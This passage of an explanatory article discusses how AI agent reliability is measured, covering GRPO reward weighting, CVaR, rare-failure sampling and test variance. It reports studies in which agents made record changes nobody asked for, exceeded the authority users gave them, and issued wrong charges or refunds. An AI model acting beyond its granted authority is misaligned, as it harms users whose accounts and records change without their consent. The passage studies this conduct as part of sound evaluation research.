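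GRPO, the algorithm that Li and colleagues used, compares several attempts at the same task. Its standard form subtracts the attempts' mean reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. With many attempts, tasks that the agent completes 10%, 50% and 90% of the time would get weights of about 3.3, 2 and 3.3, so GRPO gives more weight to hard and nearly mastered tasks than to those in between. With few attempts, all of them often get the same reward, and the agent then learns nothing from them. For example, if an agent succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no failure.

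CVaR is more informative when rewards have many possible values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trained on people's judgements scores each response. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version that maximises the CVaR of these scores instead of their mean. If the responses come from many prompts, though, the worst fraction may be mostly answers to difficult prompts. Training would then focus more on those prompts than on reducing inconsistency between answers to the same prompt.

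Rare failures are hard to train away because the model hardly ever produces them. Sixteen samples have only a 1.6% chance of including an output that occurs once in a thousand. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) presents a method that learns a separate sampling distribution to produce low-reward outputs more often, so that the model can learn to avoid them before they appear in ordinary use.

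### What success rates leave out

Success rates ignore the size of the loss, as VaR can. An agent that stops and asks for help scores 0, the same as one that refunds the wrong customer. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs and found that 81% had ended normally after the agent used a tool that changes records. In 43%, the agent had made an extra change that nobody asked for.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. They report safety separately, using a language model to judge how often agents break rules and how severe the violations are. Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

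*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) measures whether agents stay within the authority that users give them. The agents exceeded it in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the other runs. This doesn't prove that consulting prevents violations, since agents may consult more often on some kinds of task.

Very rare failures may not appear in a test. A disaster that happens once in a thousand runs has a 72% chance of never occurring in 330 runs, the total from five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. Li and colleagues' 10,140 runs per model would include about ten such disasters, but each would lower the success rate only as much as an ordinary failure.

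Tests also cover only the changes that researchers think of, such as new wallpaper or renamed data fields. Other conditions can change even between two rounds of the same test. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks, and its result varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of them. When they repeated the test on 50 of those tasks with the same settings, the result varied on 46%. They treat each figure as an estimate that more runs would make more precise. But the gap is large for chance alone, and the agent's working conditions may have changed between the two rounds.

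Such a change can affect every run at once, and then the runs are no longer independent. Suppose an agent completes a refund in all 20 test runs, and the company then redesigns its refund page in a way the agent can't handle. All later runs will fail, and more test runs on the old page would not have revealed the problem.
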